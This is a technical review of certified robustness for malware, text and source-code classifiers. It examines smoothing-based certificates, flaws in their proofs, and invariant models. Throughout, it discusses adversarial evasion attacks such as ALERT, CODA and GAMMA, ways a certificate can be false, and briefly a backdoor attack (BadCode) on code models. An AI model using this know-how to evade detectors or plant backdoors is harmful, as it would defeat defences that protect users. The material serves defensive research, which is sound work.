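At this rate, a 247 KB file keeps about 1,235 bytes. On average, only about six pairs of the remaining bytes were adjacent in the original, and a run of three adjacent bytes survives in roughly one copy in 30. The base classifier almost never receives a complete machine instruction longer than two bytes, so its output can't be based on an analysis of what the program does.

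Huang and colleagues suggest that the base classifier relies on signals that withstand deletion, such as file size or the frequency of each byte value, or on signals that appear in many places. A sample of 1,235 bytes is enough to estimate the share of zero bytes in a file to within about three percentage points. They also point out that 1,000 copies together contain most of the file, even at 99.9% deletion. (The expected share is about 63% at 99.9% deletion and 99% at 99.5% deletion.) This second explanation seems weaker, because the base classifier judges each copy separately and cannot combine clues from different copies.

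A short function has too few tokens for this deletion rate. With 99.5% deletion, 61% of the copies of a 100-token function would be empty. The base classifier gives every empty copy the same label, so that label would win the vote for every 100-token function, defective or not. A certified radius of 137 tokens would also require every function that short to have the same label as an empty file, because the radius includes deleting the whole function.

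### Instructions, patches and feature groups

To certify edits to whole machine instructions, Huang and colleagues used Ghidra, a disassembler, to find the instructions in each file and then deleted them at random. Bytes outside instructions, such as headers and data, remained separate units. At a 99.5% deletion rate, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, now counted in these units instead of bytes. Rewriting a six-byte instruction therefore counts as one edit instead of up to six.

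The gain for a typical file appears to be small. A radius of 137 units is 0.0589% of the median file, against 0.0555% when the units are bytes, so grouping shortens the sequence by only about 6%, presumably because most of the bytes are not instructions. Certification also took more than twice as long. One edited byte can change more than one unit if it changes how the disassembler splits the bytes after it.

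DRSM, which Saha and co-authors published in 2023, covers much larger changes by restricting where they occur. It cuts the file into chunks, runs MalConv on each one and takes a majority vote. If a 2 MB file is cut into 20 chunks of 100 KB, an attacker who overwrites one continuous patch of up to 100 KB alters at most two chunks and therefore at most two votes. The attack cannot change the verdict if the lead is more than four votes, for example 13 to 7. This guarantee holds with certainty because the certifier runs the model on every chunk.

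A 100 KB patch is about 700 times RS-Del's median radius, but the guarantee assumes that the attacker changes only one region. Changing one byte in each of ten chunks can tie even a unanimous vote. Inserting a byte near the start is also a problem because it shifts content across every later chunk boundary. Huang and colleagues object that attacks such as Disp and Slack are not limited to one patch.

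A more recent design works on features instead of bytes. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each Windows executable by 2,381 numbers, which cover properties such as byte frequencies, headers and imported libraries, and sort these features into groups of about 50. They then make 50 altered copies, each time setting a random 20% of the groups to zero and adding Gaussian noise to a tenth of the features in the other groups. They take a vote over the classifier's predictions on these copies and calculate the radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a unanimous vote gives a radius slightly below 0.3.

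This radius is a Euclidean distance in feature space and has no fixed equivalent in bytes. Inserting one byte can change several features, by amounts that depend on the file and on how the features are scaled.

More seriously, the formula does not apply to this noise. Its proof requires Gaussian noise on every feature, but here most features keep their exact values in most copies. Suppose the base classifier labels a file malicious unless one particular feature is exactly 0.51. If a file's value for that feature is 0.50, essentially every copy is labelled malicious, and the formula certifies a radius of almost 0.3. If an attacker raises the value by 0.01, the classifier receives exactly 0.51 in 72% of the copies (80% of groups survive, and 90% of their features get no noise), so the vote changes and the certificate is false.

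The experiments also provide little evidence about real evasion. Giri and colleagues rewrote malicious files with PyMetaEngine, which alters machine code without changing its function. The undefended detector caught 99.80% of them, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The detectors differed clearly only after the researchers also added artificial noise to the features. With noise in 40% of the groups, recall was 84.14% for the undefended detector and 99.60% for the smoothed one, but the smoothed detector had been trained on similar noise.

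### Radii of a few words on text

Text classification is closer to code in input length and in the models it uses. In the CERT-ED experiments, Huang and colleagues randomly deleted whole words and used the transformer RoBERTa as the base classifier. They tried deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95% on five datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the result they highlighted and the ceiling for the deletion rate used.

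| Dataset and task | Average words | Accuracy without smoothing | Deletion rate | Accuracy with smoothing | Median radius, words | Ceiling, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 94.8% | 80% | 93.3% | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 231 | 93.5% | 90% | 88.3% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 98.0% | 90% | 97.8% | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 90% | 98.3% | 6 | 6 |
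| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 94.2% | 95% | 92.1% | 8 | 13 |

These certificates cover a full-sized transformer, which LipsLev and the other deterministic methods could not handle.

Only the spam and LUN median radii reach their ceilings. On the other three datasets the votes are too divided, so both the classifier and the noise limit the radius. Film reviews and spam emails have almost the same average length, but at the same deletion rate the median radius is 2 for reviews and 6 for emails. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. The sentiment of a review can depend on a single adjective or a "not" that most of the shortened copies will have lost, whereas signs of unreliable news appear throughout a text. Raising the deletion rate to 95% increases the radius for reviews to 3 but lowers accuracy to 85.6%, while the radius for spam rises to 10 with no loss of accuracy.

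Defect detection resembles the film reviews in this respect, since a missing check is at least as local as a missing "not".

The researchers compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, which hides words instead of deleting them and certifies only substitutions. The two methods' median certified radii were the same on four datasets, and CERT-ED's was one word larger on SatNews. In tests with five attacks, CERT-ED was more robust than RanMASK to every attack that substitutes words or alters characters. After the TextFooler attack on AG-News, CERT-ED still classified 56.1% of texts correctly, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK and 22.1% for the undefended model.

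RanMASK did better than CERT-ED against Clare and BAE-I, which can also insert words, on the two datasets above with the smallest radii, AG-News and IMDB, even though CERT-ED's certificate covers insertions and RanMASK's doesn't. The test favoured RanMASK to some extent, because each attack stopped after ten minutes and CERT-ED runs about three times as fast, so attackers could query it more often. On AG-News, Clare averaged 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK. On SatNews, Clare ran out of time on every text, so we can't infer anything about robustness from the unchanged accuracy there.

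### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed deletion rate leaves few words of a short text and more than necessary of a long one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the rate with the length of the text. When the rate is above its minimum, the method keeps the same number of words on average, regardless of length.

Suppose the average text has 230 words and the minimum deletion rate is 90%, so 23 words remain. For a 1,000-word email, a fixed 90% rate would keep 100 words, and the maximum certified radius would still be 6. AdaptDel keeps 23 words, a deletion rate of 97.7%, which allows a radius of up to 29. Texts shorter than average stay at 90%, because a lower rate could leave them with no certificate.

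Inserting a word complicates the proof because it changes the text's length and therefore the deletion rate. A shortened copy that both texts can produce no longer has the same probability under each. The change depends only on the two lengths and the number of surviving words, so the certifier can calculate the worst case, in which the winning votes came from the copies that lose the most probability. It repeats this calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions up to the radius, without running the model again.

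A second version, AdaptDel+, groups training texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. Across four datasets, the two versions increased the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, and their accuracy was at most two points below that of CERT-ED and RanMASK. The gain was uneven across texts, and on Yelp reviews most of it went to the longest quarter.

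Huang and colleagues also report an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of texts that a certificate covers, which corresponds to increasing the radius by four or five words. Each additional edit can involve any of about 50,000 words at any of several hundred places, which multiplies the number of texts by up to about ten million. In the CERT-ED results for spam, a radius of 6 covers about 10^39 texts and a radius of 10 covers about 10^67, or six to seven orders of magnitude per word.

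Long source files could benefit in the same way, but most defect detectors read one function at a time, and a 100-token function would gain little.

### Does a certificate make a detector secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One of their objections is that an adversarial example can itself be certified. If GAMMA alters a malicious file so that RS-Del classifies it as benign, the altered file can receive a certificate as large as that of a program that is actually benign.

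Cullen and colleagues also complain that practitioners have no clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes. The malware results support this complaint, since a buyer would have to compare 137 bytes anywhere in the file with 100 KB in one place and with 0.3 in feature space, and the last figure comes from a formula that doesn't apply. Cullen and colleagues' third concern is that users may expect too much of a "guaranteed" defence. Someone who hears that a detector is provably robust is unlikely to realise that the guarantee may cover changes to only 0.06% of a file.

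One reply to the first objection is to consider many files instead of one. Certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes means that, apart from occasional false certificates, an attacker who changes at most 128 bytes in each file can defeat the detector on no more than about 9% of files like those in the test set. This holds for any search method, but it assumes that future malware will resemble the test set, and attackers have a strong incentive to make it different.

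Huang and colleagues add that their certificates cover every possible byte change, whereas a real attacker must keep the program working, so a detector may be robust beyond its certified radius. This is sound, but their own tests with Slack and GAMMA show that smoothing can also make a detector less robust outside the radius. They also argue that edit distance measures the attacker's effort, but this doesn't hold for GAMMA, which adds two megabytes by copying them from other programs.

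## Sampled certificates for source code: the ENBECOME study and its proof

A smoothing method can add noise to source code by replacing every occurrence of an identifier with the same random new name, and the altered program still behaves like the original. Ordinary text and executables don't allow this kind of noise. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2023) uses such renaming in CodeDenoise, a tool that tries to find and correct a code model's mistakes while the model is in use.

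CodeDenoise makes copies of the input program and renames a few randomly chosen identifiers in each one. If most copies get a different answer from the original, the tool treats the original answer as a probable mistake. It then uses the model's attention weights to find the identifier that contributed most to that answer, and replaces it with a name that a second model predicts from the surrounding code. In one example, a model mistook a bubble sort for a selection sort because one variable was named `a1_selection`. Renaming the variable to `count` corrected the answer, but none of 20 randomly chosen names did. Across 18 models, CodeDenoise corrected an average of 21.91% of wrong answers and took 0.48 seconds per input.

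Tian and colleagues borrow from randomized smoothing the idea of voting over altered copies of a program, but they prove nothing about renamings outside the sample. They cap the number of identifiers renamed in each copy and compare this cap to a certified radius. But the cap is a setting for the noise, while the radius in Cohen and colleagues' method is a result of the proof.

### From votes to a radius

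Han and colleagues' method, ENBECOME, issues certificates for renaming, and they describe it as the first to do so for models that analyse code. A later certificate, in *GenOS* (2026), concerns systems that generate code. ENBECOME works with an existing model without retraining it or accessing its weights. It picks some of a program's identifiers at random and inserts, replaces or deletes randomly chosen characters in each, with more edits for longer names, so `env` might become `enQ` or `nv`. The model labels 100 altered copies, and ENBECOME returns the most common label.

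The certificate adapts the masking bound by counting each distinct identifier as one position. Suppose a program has h distinct identifiers, an attacker renames r of them, and the noise then leaves k untouched. β is defined and calculated as for masking, so it is the probability that those k include at least one identifier that the attacker renamed.

The certifier calculates a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the correct label's share of the vote, each with an error probability of 0.001. Starting from r = 0, it raises r for as long as

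L − β · U > 1/2.

Levine and Feizi's condition for masked images subtracts β itself. Multiplying β by U makes the condition easier to satisfy whenever the vote is divided.

If the noise leaves one of the seven identifiers in the 100-token function untouched and all 100 votes agree, L is 0.933 and U is almost 1. For three renamings, β is 3/7 and the left-hand side is 0.505, just enough to pass. For four, the left-hand side falls to 0.362, which is too low to pass.

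Han and colleagues first define k as the number of identifiers that the noise alters, but in their proof it is the number left unaltered. Suppose the noise alters six of seven identifiers. If k counts the unaltered one, the rule can certify three renamings, as above. If k counts the six altered ones, β is 0.857 for a single renaming, so the rule can't certify any.

The meaning of the reported radius is also unclear. Han and colleagues write that the algorithm raises r until the test fails, then returns r, and that the guarantee covers programs with fewer than r renamed identifiers. In the example above, the algorithm would return 4, but the guarantee would cover only 3 renamings. Their abstract, however, presents the mean of the returned values as the number of renamings an attacker can make without effect. If the description of the algorithm is accurate, every positive radius is one higher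 than the number of renamings it covers, and the reported means are too high by up to 1.

The algorithm takes the correct label as an input and abstains if the vote disagrees with it. The correct label is known for a test set but not for new code, where a user would have to certify whichever label won the vote. The user would then need a fresh batch of copies for the bounds, as in RS-Del.

### Results on defect and clone detection

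With CodeBERT as the base classifier, the mean radius was 1.63 for defect detection, where functions have an average of 6.55 identifiers. For clone detection, the mean radius was 2.39, against an average of 8.20 identifiers. Han and colleagues also divide each radius by the number of identifiers in the program before averaging, which gives 29% for defect detection and 31% for clone detection.

Smoothing also made the three attacks tested (MHM, ALERT and CODA) much less successful. On defect detection, it reduced their average success rate from 42.43% to 9.74%. RoPGen and SPACE, two defences that retrain the model, reduced the rate only to 21.77% and 27.29%, but their accuracy was one to two points higher. On clone detection, smoothing reduced the average success rate from 21.51% to 1.33% and left accuracy at 96.72%. The abstract reports a 0.29% drop in accuracy on defect detection, but the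 detailed results show a rise of that size, from 61.86% to 62.15%.

These success rates may be optimistic. Han and colleagues define the rate over a set of altered programs, one for each original. If they made these programs by attacking the undefended model, they tested the smoothed model only against attacks designed for a different model. Such transferred attacks can be much weaker against the new model, as the white-box Disp attack was against RS-Del.

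The certificate doesn't cover CODA's structural edits at any radius. Smoothing still lowered CODA's success rate on defect detection from 44.39% to 11.70%, perhaps because the attack also depends on the names it chooses. Smoothing also helped against backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker plants during training. The certificate doesn't cover backdoors either, but the success rate of one such attack, BadCode, fell from 91.55% to 42.31% on defect detection.

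The next table compares five base classifiers on defect detection, with ALERT as the attack. StarCoder and CodeLlama are large language models for code.

| Base classifier | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, smoothed | ALERT success, undefended | ALERT success, smoothed | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.31% | 63.10% | 79.11% | 25.46% | 1.43 |
| CodeBERT | 61.86% | 62.15% | 46.80% | 8.74% | 1.85 |
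| CodeT5 | 64.20% | 63.61% | 77.88% | 13.32% | 1.61 |
| StarCoder | 50.14% | 49.01% | 86.54% | 30.04% | 1.74 |
| CodeLlama | 48.16% | 45.75% | 68.74% | 28.65% | 1.02 |

CodeBERT's mean radius is 1.85 here and 1.63 in the main results, presumably because the test samples differ. A larger mean radius isn't associated with better resistance to attack. StarCoder has the second-largest radius but is the least resistant after smoothing.

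ENBECOME took 0.724 seconds per function to label the 100 copies for defect detection, compared with 0.010 for RoPGen and 0.015 for SPACE. The true gap is wider, because ENBECOME's figure excludes the time for generating the copies, which the study lists separately as preparation. Generating them took 1,328 seconds for 1,000 functions, and every new function needs its own copies, so ENBECOME's total is about two seconds per function. RoPGen needs 39 hours of retraining and SPACE 37 minutes, but only once. On these figures, ENBECOME's total time exceeds SPACE's after about 1,100 functions and RoPGen's after about 69,000.

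### What a mean radius hides

Defect detection has two labels here, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. StarCoder does no better, and smoothed CodeLlama does worse, at 45.75%. Reversing all of CodeLlama's answers would raise its accuracy to only 54.25%. The mean radii of 1.74 for StarCoder and 1.02 for CodeLlama therefore measure how stable the models' answers are, but those answers carry almost no information about defects.

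A model that ignores its input would do well on this measure. Suppose half the functions in a test set are safe, each function has seven identifiers, and the noise leaves one of them unchanged. A classifier that always answers "safe" gets unanimous votes, so ENBECOME's rule certifies three renamings for every safe function. Defective functions count as zero, so the classifier's mean radius is 1.5, higher than GraphCodeBERT's. If the algorithm returns 4 where it has certified 3, the mean is 2.0, higher than that of any of the five models in the table.

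For Gaussian noise, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* proves that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach any average certified radius, given enough samples. Masking limits the radius to about half the number of identifiers, but the constant classifier still gets the largest radius available.

The number of samples can also change which of two models looks better. The paper compares a constant classifier, which is right on half of a balanced dataset, with one that gets 90% of the votes right on every input. With 50 samples per input, the constant classifier has the higher mean radius (0.565 against 0.544). With 100 samples, the useful classifier does (0.756 against 0.750), and with 200, the constant one does again (0.913 against 0.909).

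This has affected the training of image classifiers. Training methods that raised the mean radius on CIFAR-10 lowered the vote share on hard images. The researchers reached the highest mean radius yet reported for that dataset by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones. They recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares instead of the mean radius. For code, this distribution would show how many functions are correctly classified and certified for one renaming, for two, and so on. The mean of 1.63 doesn't determine any of these numbers. Accuracy gives only an upper limit on them. Smoothed CodeBERT's certified accuracy can't exceed about 62% at any radius, and smoothed CodeLlama's can't exceed 46%.

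### Character edits leave traces of the name

More fundamentally, the proof behind these radii has two faulty steps. The evidence for both is the published algebra, not an experiment. The code Han and colleagues released may differ from the paper's description.

Theorem 1 in ENBECOME states that if an attacker renames at most r identifiers, the correct label's vote share falls by at most β times its upper bound. The answer therefore stays the same if L − βU is more than one half (Theorem 2). The proof of Theorem 1 divides the altered copies into those where the noise has altered every identifier that the attacker renamed and those where at least one of the attacker's names is still intact.

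The proof assumes that copies in the first group are the same whether they come from the original program x or the renamed program x′, so their votes cancel out. This holds for masking because a mask hides the old and new names equally well, but it doesn't hold for character edits. If an attacker renames `buffer` to `payload`, the noise might turn the old name into `bufQer` and the new one into `pQyload`. The base classifier then receives two different programs and may label them differently.

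The rule doesn't depend on how much the noise changes each name. Han and colleagues control this with a perturbation rate, the share of characters to edit in each selected identifier, but β depends only on h, k and r. At a rate of zero, which they test as the undefended baseline, all 100 copies are identical to the original, so the vote is always unanimous. With k = 1, the rule would then certify three renamings for every function with seven identifiers that the undefended CodeBERT classifies correctly. Yet ALERT fools this model in 47% of cases, and the sorting example from Tian and colleagues shows that a single renaming can change a code model's answer.

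Raising the rate doesn't fix the proof. Suppose the base classifier answers "safe" if any identifier is longer than 20 characters, and "defective" otherwise. A function has seven identifiers of at most eight characters each. Even with one edit for every character, no altered name can exceed 16 characters, so the classifier answers "defective" on every copy, and the rule again certifies three renamings. Suppose an attacker then renames one identifier to a 60-character name. If insertions and deletions are equally likely, the altered name will almost never shrink to 20 characters, so nearly every vote changes to "safe" and the true radius is zero.

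Real code models don't work like this, and the measured attack success rates suggest that character edits weaken many harmful names. Even at a rate of 0.3, which leaves most characters of a name intact, ALERT's success rate fell to 10.2%, compared with 9.1% at a rate of 1.0. The effect of the names ALERT finds apparently depends on their exact spelling. These results make ENBECOME a plausible practical defence, but they don't show that every renaming within the reported radius leaves the answer unchanged.

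CodeDenoise's noise comes closer to what the proof requires because it replaces the whole name with one drawn from a vocabulary, leaving no trace of the old spelling. A proof would still have to account for a slight difference between the candidate lists for x and x′, since each list excludes names already in the program. But CodeDenoise may rename only a few identifiers per copy, and a certificate for even one renaming would require noise that replaces more than half of the program's identifiers.

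### When a product is not a bound

The other fault would remain even if ENBECOME used masks. After the votes in the first group cancel out, the proof has to limit how many correct votes come from copies that contain one of the renamed identifiers intact. It claims that

P(correct vote and overlap) ≤ P(correct vote) × P(overlap),

where "overlap" means that the untouched identifiers include a renamed one. The two sides are equal if the events are independent. If overlap makes a correct vote more likely, the left side is larger and the inequality is false. An attacker wants exactly this situation, since the identifiers worth renaming are those that lead the model to the correct answer.

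Consider a function with 20 identifiers and a smoothing method that keeps one and masks the rest. There are only 20 masked copies, and the certifier can run the model on all of them. Suppose 12 of the copies get the label "defective", so the vote share is 0.6. For three renamings, β is 3/20, or 0.15, and the rule gives

0.6 − 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.51.

This is more than one half, so the rule certifies three renamings. But if an attacker renames three of the 12 identifiers that produce the "defective" votes, and the new names produce "safe" votes, only nine of the 20 votes are still "defective". The share falls to 0.45 and the answer changes. That is a loss of 0.15, more than the 0.09 allowed for in the proof.

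The same thing can happen with seven identifiers. If the method keeps one name in each masked copy and five of the seven copies get the correct label, the rule gives 0.51 for two renamings and certifies them. Renaming the identifiers kept in two of those five copies can leave three correct votes out of seven.

With only 100 random copies, this fault would seldom produce a false certificate, because the bounds on the vote share are wide. In the example with 20 identifiers, 60 votes out of 100 give a lower bound of about 0.44, and the rule certifies nothing. With 60,000 votes out of 100,000, the number of samples that Cohen and colleagues used, L is 0.595 and U is 0.605. The rule then gives 0.504 for three renamings and issues the false certificate. Taking more samples normally makes a certificate tighter without making it less reliable, but with this rule it makes false certificates more likely.

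At the default of 100 votes, the character edits are therefore the more serious problem. When the vote is unanimous, the product makes almost no difference, but character edits can still invalidate a certificate, as the 60-character name does.

### The same step in RanMASK

RanMASK, the word-masking method that Huang and colleagues compared with CERT-ED, handles this step correctly in its theorem but not in its algorithm. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, replace the factor P(correct vote) with a conditional probability,

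γ = P(correct vote | overlap),

the share of correct votes among only those copies that show at least one changed word. (They call this quantity β, the letter used here for the probability of overlap.) The vote share can then fall by at most γβ. In the example with 20 identifiers, the three renamed ones all produced correct votes, so γ is 1 and the limit is 0.15, exactly what the attacker achieved.

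Using this theorem requires the largest value γ can take over all choices of changed words. Zeng and colleagues instead chose the words at random, estimated γ for each choice and took the average. They found that this average was very close to the ordinary vote share on AG-News and SST-2, so they substituted the vote share for γ in their algorithm. This substitution gives the same product as ENBECOME's rule.

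The close match would occur with any classifier or text, because every masked copy shows the same number of words. If an attacker chooses words at random, each copy is equally likely to show a changed one, so the classifier gives those that do the same mix of labels, on average, as the rest. The small differences that Zeng and colleagues measured must come from sampling. Their approximation is right for an attacker who picks words at random, but a certificate has to hold for one who picks the most influential words.

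RanMASK's published algorithm also returns a radius that is one too large. It starts with zero changed words, adds one each time the test passes, and returns the first number that fails. The error is clear in the AG-News results. The table compares the reported median radii with the largest radius masking can certify for a text of 38 words, the average length in that dataset.

| Words masked | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Ceiling for 38 words |
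|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 85% | 92.2% | 4 | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 5 |

With 40% of the words masked, a single changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, so even a unanimous vote cannot certify the text against that change. All correctly classified texts with a clear majority nevertheless get a radius of 1, because the test passes with zero changes. The median radius of 5 that Zeng and colleagues highlight at 90% masking should therefore be at most 4, even before any correction for γ.

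The error recurs in later work. *MaskPure* (2024), another defence for text classifiers, uses the same approximation and reports a median radius of 1 with only 10% of the words masked. At that rate, a changed word is visible in nine out of ten copies.

ENBECOME's description contains the same loop, but Han and colleagues correctly state that the guarantee covers fewer than r renamings. Comparing radii across these studies requires knowing which convention each one follows.

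### A rule that holds

Two changes would make ENBECOME's proof work. The noise should replace each selected identifier with a fixed placeholder, such as `VAR3` for the third identifier in order of first appearance, so that no trace of the old name survives. The test should then subtract β itself:

L − β > 1/2.

This is Levine and Feizi's condition applied to identifiers, and it holds whichever ones the attacker renames.

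For a function with seven identifiers, the certifier can run the model on every masked copy instead of sampling, so L is the exact vote share. The table shows how many copies must get the winning label.

| Names kept | Masked copies | Votes needed for radius 1 | For radius 2 | For radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 21 | 17 | impossible | impossible |
| 3 | 35 | 33 | impossible | impossible |

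Keeping one name gives the largest radii and takes the least computation. At the speed Han and colleagues measured, seven runs of CodeBERT would take about 0.05 seconds. Functions with one or two identifiers can't get a certificate for any renaming, because a single renamed identifier would be visible in at least half of the copies.

Nobody seems to have reported certified accuracy for this version. That accuracy depends on how well a model classifies functions in which all names but one are placeholders. Li and colleagues' test of vulnerability detectors with neutral names is encouraging because average accuracy dropped only slightly, but many individual answers may still have changed. A developer could probably reduce this effect by training the model on masked functions, as Zeng and colleagues did for text, but ENBECOME would then lose its main convenience, which is that it needs no training.

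Keeping even one real name limits the radius. If the method replaces all seven names with placeholders, β is zero, and every consistently renamed version of the function becomes the same text. A single run of the model then gives the answer for all of them, so no vote is needed and there is no limit on the number of renamings.

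## Models that cannot change their answer under renaming or reordering

Replacing every name with a placeholder gives a program a canonical form, one agreed version shared by all programs that differ only by certain edits. Let c be the normalizer, the tool that computes this form, and let f be any model that reads the result. If x and x′ differ only by edits of the chosen kind, then c(x) = c(x′), so

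f(c(x)) = f(c(x′)).

The proof assumes nothing about f except that it always gives the same answer to the same text. It therefore applies to a transformer of any size, needs no sampling, and holds for any number of edits.

Suppose the 100-token function contains the three lines in the first column below, which use all seven of its identifiers. An attacker renames all seven, and the normalizer then numbers the new names in order of first appearance.

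| Original | Renamed | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|
| `int load(char *buf, char *src, int len) {` | `int safe(char *key, char *tmp, int ok) {` | `int VAR1(char *VAR2, char *VAR3, int VAR4) {` |
| `int max = 64, n = 0;` | `int zero = 64, nil = 0;` | `int VAR5 = 64, VAR6 = 0;` |
| `for (int i = 0; i < len; i++)` | `for (int end = 0; end < ok; end++)` | `for (int VAR7 = 0; VAR7 < VAR4; VAR7++)` |

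Numbering names in order of first appearance turns the original and renamed versions into the same text, because renaming doesn't move any tokens or give two variables the same name. The fourth new name in the original is still the fourth new name in the renamed version. Numbering the names alphabetically would fail, since `buf` comes first in the original but its replacement, `key`, comes second in the renamed version.

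No normalizer can give all programs that behave alike the same canonical form while giving programs that behave differently different forms, because comparing these forms would then be a way to decide program equivalence, which is undecidable.

### Names the normalizer has to keep

Changing some names changes what a program does. The C library functions `memcpy` and `memmove` take the same arguments, but only `memmove` works correctly when the source and destination overlap, so replacing `memcpy` with `memmove` can fix a bug. If the normalizer replaced both names with the same placeholder, the model would give the buggy and fixed functions the same answer. The normalizer therefore has to keep library names. An attacker can still wrap `memcpy` in a new function with any name, but a certificate for renaming doesn't cover this because it adds code.

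Other names are only sometimes safe to change. Renaming an exported function can break code in other files that calls it by name. In languages with reflection, such as Java and Python, renaming a method can break a program that looks it up from a string at run time. If the normalizer replaces such names, the certificate still holds, but it also covers programs that behave differently from the original. If the normalizer keeps them, an attacker who controls the whole project can rename an exported function along with all its callers, and the certificate won't cover the change. A detector that processes one function at a time often can't determine which names are safe to replace.

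The proof also assumes that the normalizer has no bugs. One possible error is to give equivalent programs different forms. In C, two loops can each declare their own variable `i`, and renaming the second one to `j` is harmless. But a normalizer that assigns a number to each distinct spelling produces different text after the renaming. To avoid this, it has to match each occurrence to its declaration. The opposite error is to give different programs the same form. Suppose a normalizer turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop by moving the increment to the end of the body. If the body contains `continue`, the new loop can skip the increment and run forever, so a correct function can get the same form as a broken one.

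Such errors seem likely, given how many faulty transformations Hort and colleagues found. But normalizers are easy to test. A developer can randomly rename identifiers in millions of programs and check that each canonical form stays the same, without running a neural network.

### Reordering and code symmetries

Reordering is harder to normalize than renaming. The statements `x = 2; y = 4;` and `y = 4; x = 2;` have the same effect, but numbering their names by first appearance gives `VAR1 = 2; VAR2 = 4;` and `VAR1 = 4; VAR2 = 2;`. A normalizer could hide the names and sort the statements before numbering, but many statements look identical without names. Choosing a consistent order for them can be as hard as deciding whether two graphs have the same structure, a problem with no known algorithm that is fast in every case.

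Pei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Code Symmetries for Learning Program Semantics*, build the symmetry into the network instead. They start from a group, a set of transformations in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. A model m is invariant to the group G if

m(g(x)) = m(x) for every g in G and every program x.

Their group comes from the program dependence graph, which has one node per statement. An edge connects two statements if the second uses or overwrites a value the first wrote, overwrites a value the first read, or if the first determines whether the second runs. The group, written Aut(PDG), contains the rearrangements of the nodes that map every edge to an edge. In `x = 2; y = 4; z = x + y;`, swapping the first two statements is in the group because both have an edge to the third.

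Attention without any information about position treats all orderings alike, so it would confuse `x = 2; x = 4;` with `x = 4; x = 2;`. Pei and colleagues' model, SymC, adds a matrix D to the attention scores before the softmax:

output = values · softmax(scores + D).

The entries of D are distances in the dependence graph. For each pair of nodes, the model finds their lowest common ancestor and measures the longest path from that ancestor to each node. Half of the attention heads use the first distance and half use the second. A rearrangement in the group leaves D unchanged, so the attention outputs move with their statements but keep their values. Their average is the same in any order, so the label cannot change.

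The theorem doesn't cover some harmless swaps. In `x = 2; y = 4; z = x + 1;`, the first two statements can be swapped safely, but only one of them has an edge to the third, so the swap isn't in the group. SymC's output may well stay the same under this swap too, because the rows and columns of D move with the statements, but that needs a separate argument.

The next table gives results for the models that Pei and colleagues tested on predicting both function names and defects. "Changed" is the share of predictions that changed when the researchers reordered statements without altering the program's behaviour.

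| Model | F1, function names | Changed | F1, defects | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymC | 36.3 | 0% | 68.8 | 0% |
| WizardCoder | 33.9 | 14% | 49.2 | 6.8% |
| CodeLlama | 31.7 | 18% | 51.0 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4 | 30.3 | 43% | 51.6 | 13.5% |
| CodeT5 | 25.4 | 16% | 63.3 | 6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.8 | 31% | 61.7 | 1.3% |
| DOBF | 16.3 | 41% | 62.4 | 2.7% |

SymC had the highest score on both tasks, despite having only about 68 million parameters and no pre-training. This suggests that invariance to reordering need not reduce accuracy. The order of independent statements has little bearing on what a function does, so the model loses little by ignoring it. A low rate of changed answers is only useful if the model also scores well. GGNN, for example, changed only 7% of its predicted function names, but its F1 score was 1.6.

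SymC has no guarantee for edits outside its group, and on those edits it no longer beat all the larger models. When predicting function names after a mix of edits that included renaming variables, adding unused statements and rewriting loops, it scored higher than GPT-4 but about 10% lower than CodeLlama. Pei and colleagues attribute this to CodeLlama's pre-training on natural language.

The guarantee also depends on the program analysis that builds the graph. SymC treats any two statements that access memory as dependent, so it can miss legal swaps. An analysis that overlooked a real dependence would be worse, because the model's answer could then stay the same after a swap that introduces a bug. Pei and colleagues note that renaming also forms a group and could fit the same framework. Deleting dead code does not form a group, because it can't be undone from the shortened program alone.

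### Embeddings that ignore names

A network can also be built to ignore renaming. *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) gives every renameable token an embedding with one part shared by all such tokens and one random part. The random part distinguishes the tokens without giving any of them a fixed meaning. This makes the model more robust to renaming but doesn't guarantee that its answer stays the same, since different random numbers can lead to different answers.

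Alpha-covariance measures a model's remaining sensitivity to renaming. If a model gives u distinct answers to n renamed versions of one input, counted after reversing the renaming in each answer, its alpha-covariance is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). Three distinct answers to ten versions give a score of 0.78, and a fully invariant model scores 1.

In *Names Don't Matter*, Işık and Li (2026) remove the randomness and prove that the score is always 1. Their transformer processes one copy of the input, called a stream, for each renameable name. In the stream for `buf`, the statement `buf[i] = len;` becomes `THIS[OTHER] = OTHER;`, and in the stream for `i` it becomes `OTHER[THIS] = OTHER;`. The network applies the same weights to every stream and shares information between streams by averaging them, except that each name's own positions keep the values from its own stream. Renaming only reorders the streams,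 which affects neither the shared weights nor the average.

The theorem is that M(f(x)) = f(M(x)), where M is the model, x is its input and f is a renaming. When the output is a formula or program, its names change in the same way as those in the input. A label such as "defective" contains no names, so it stays the same.

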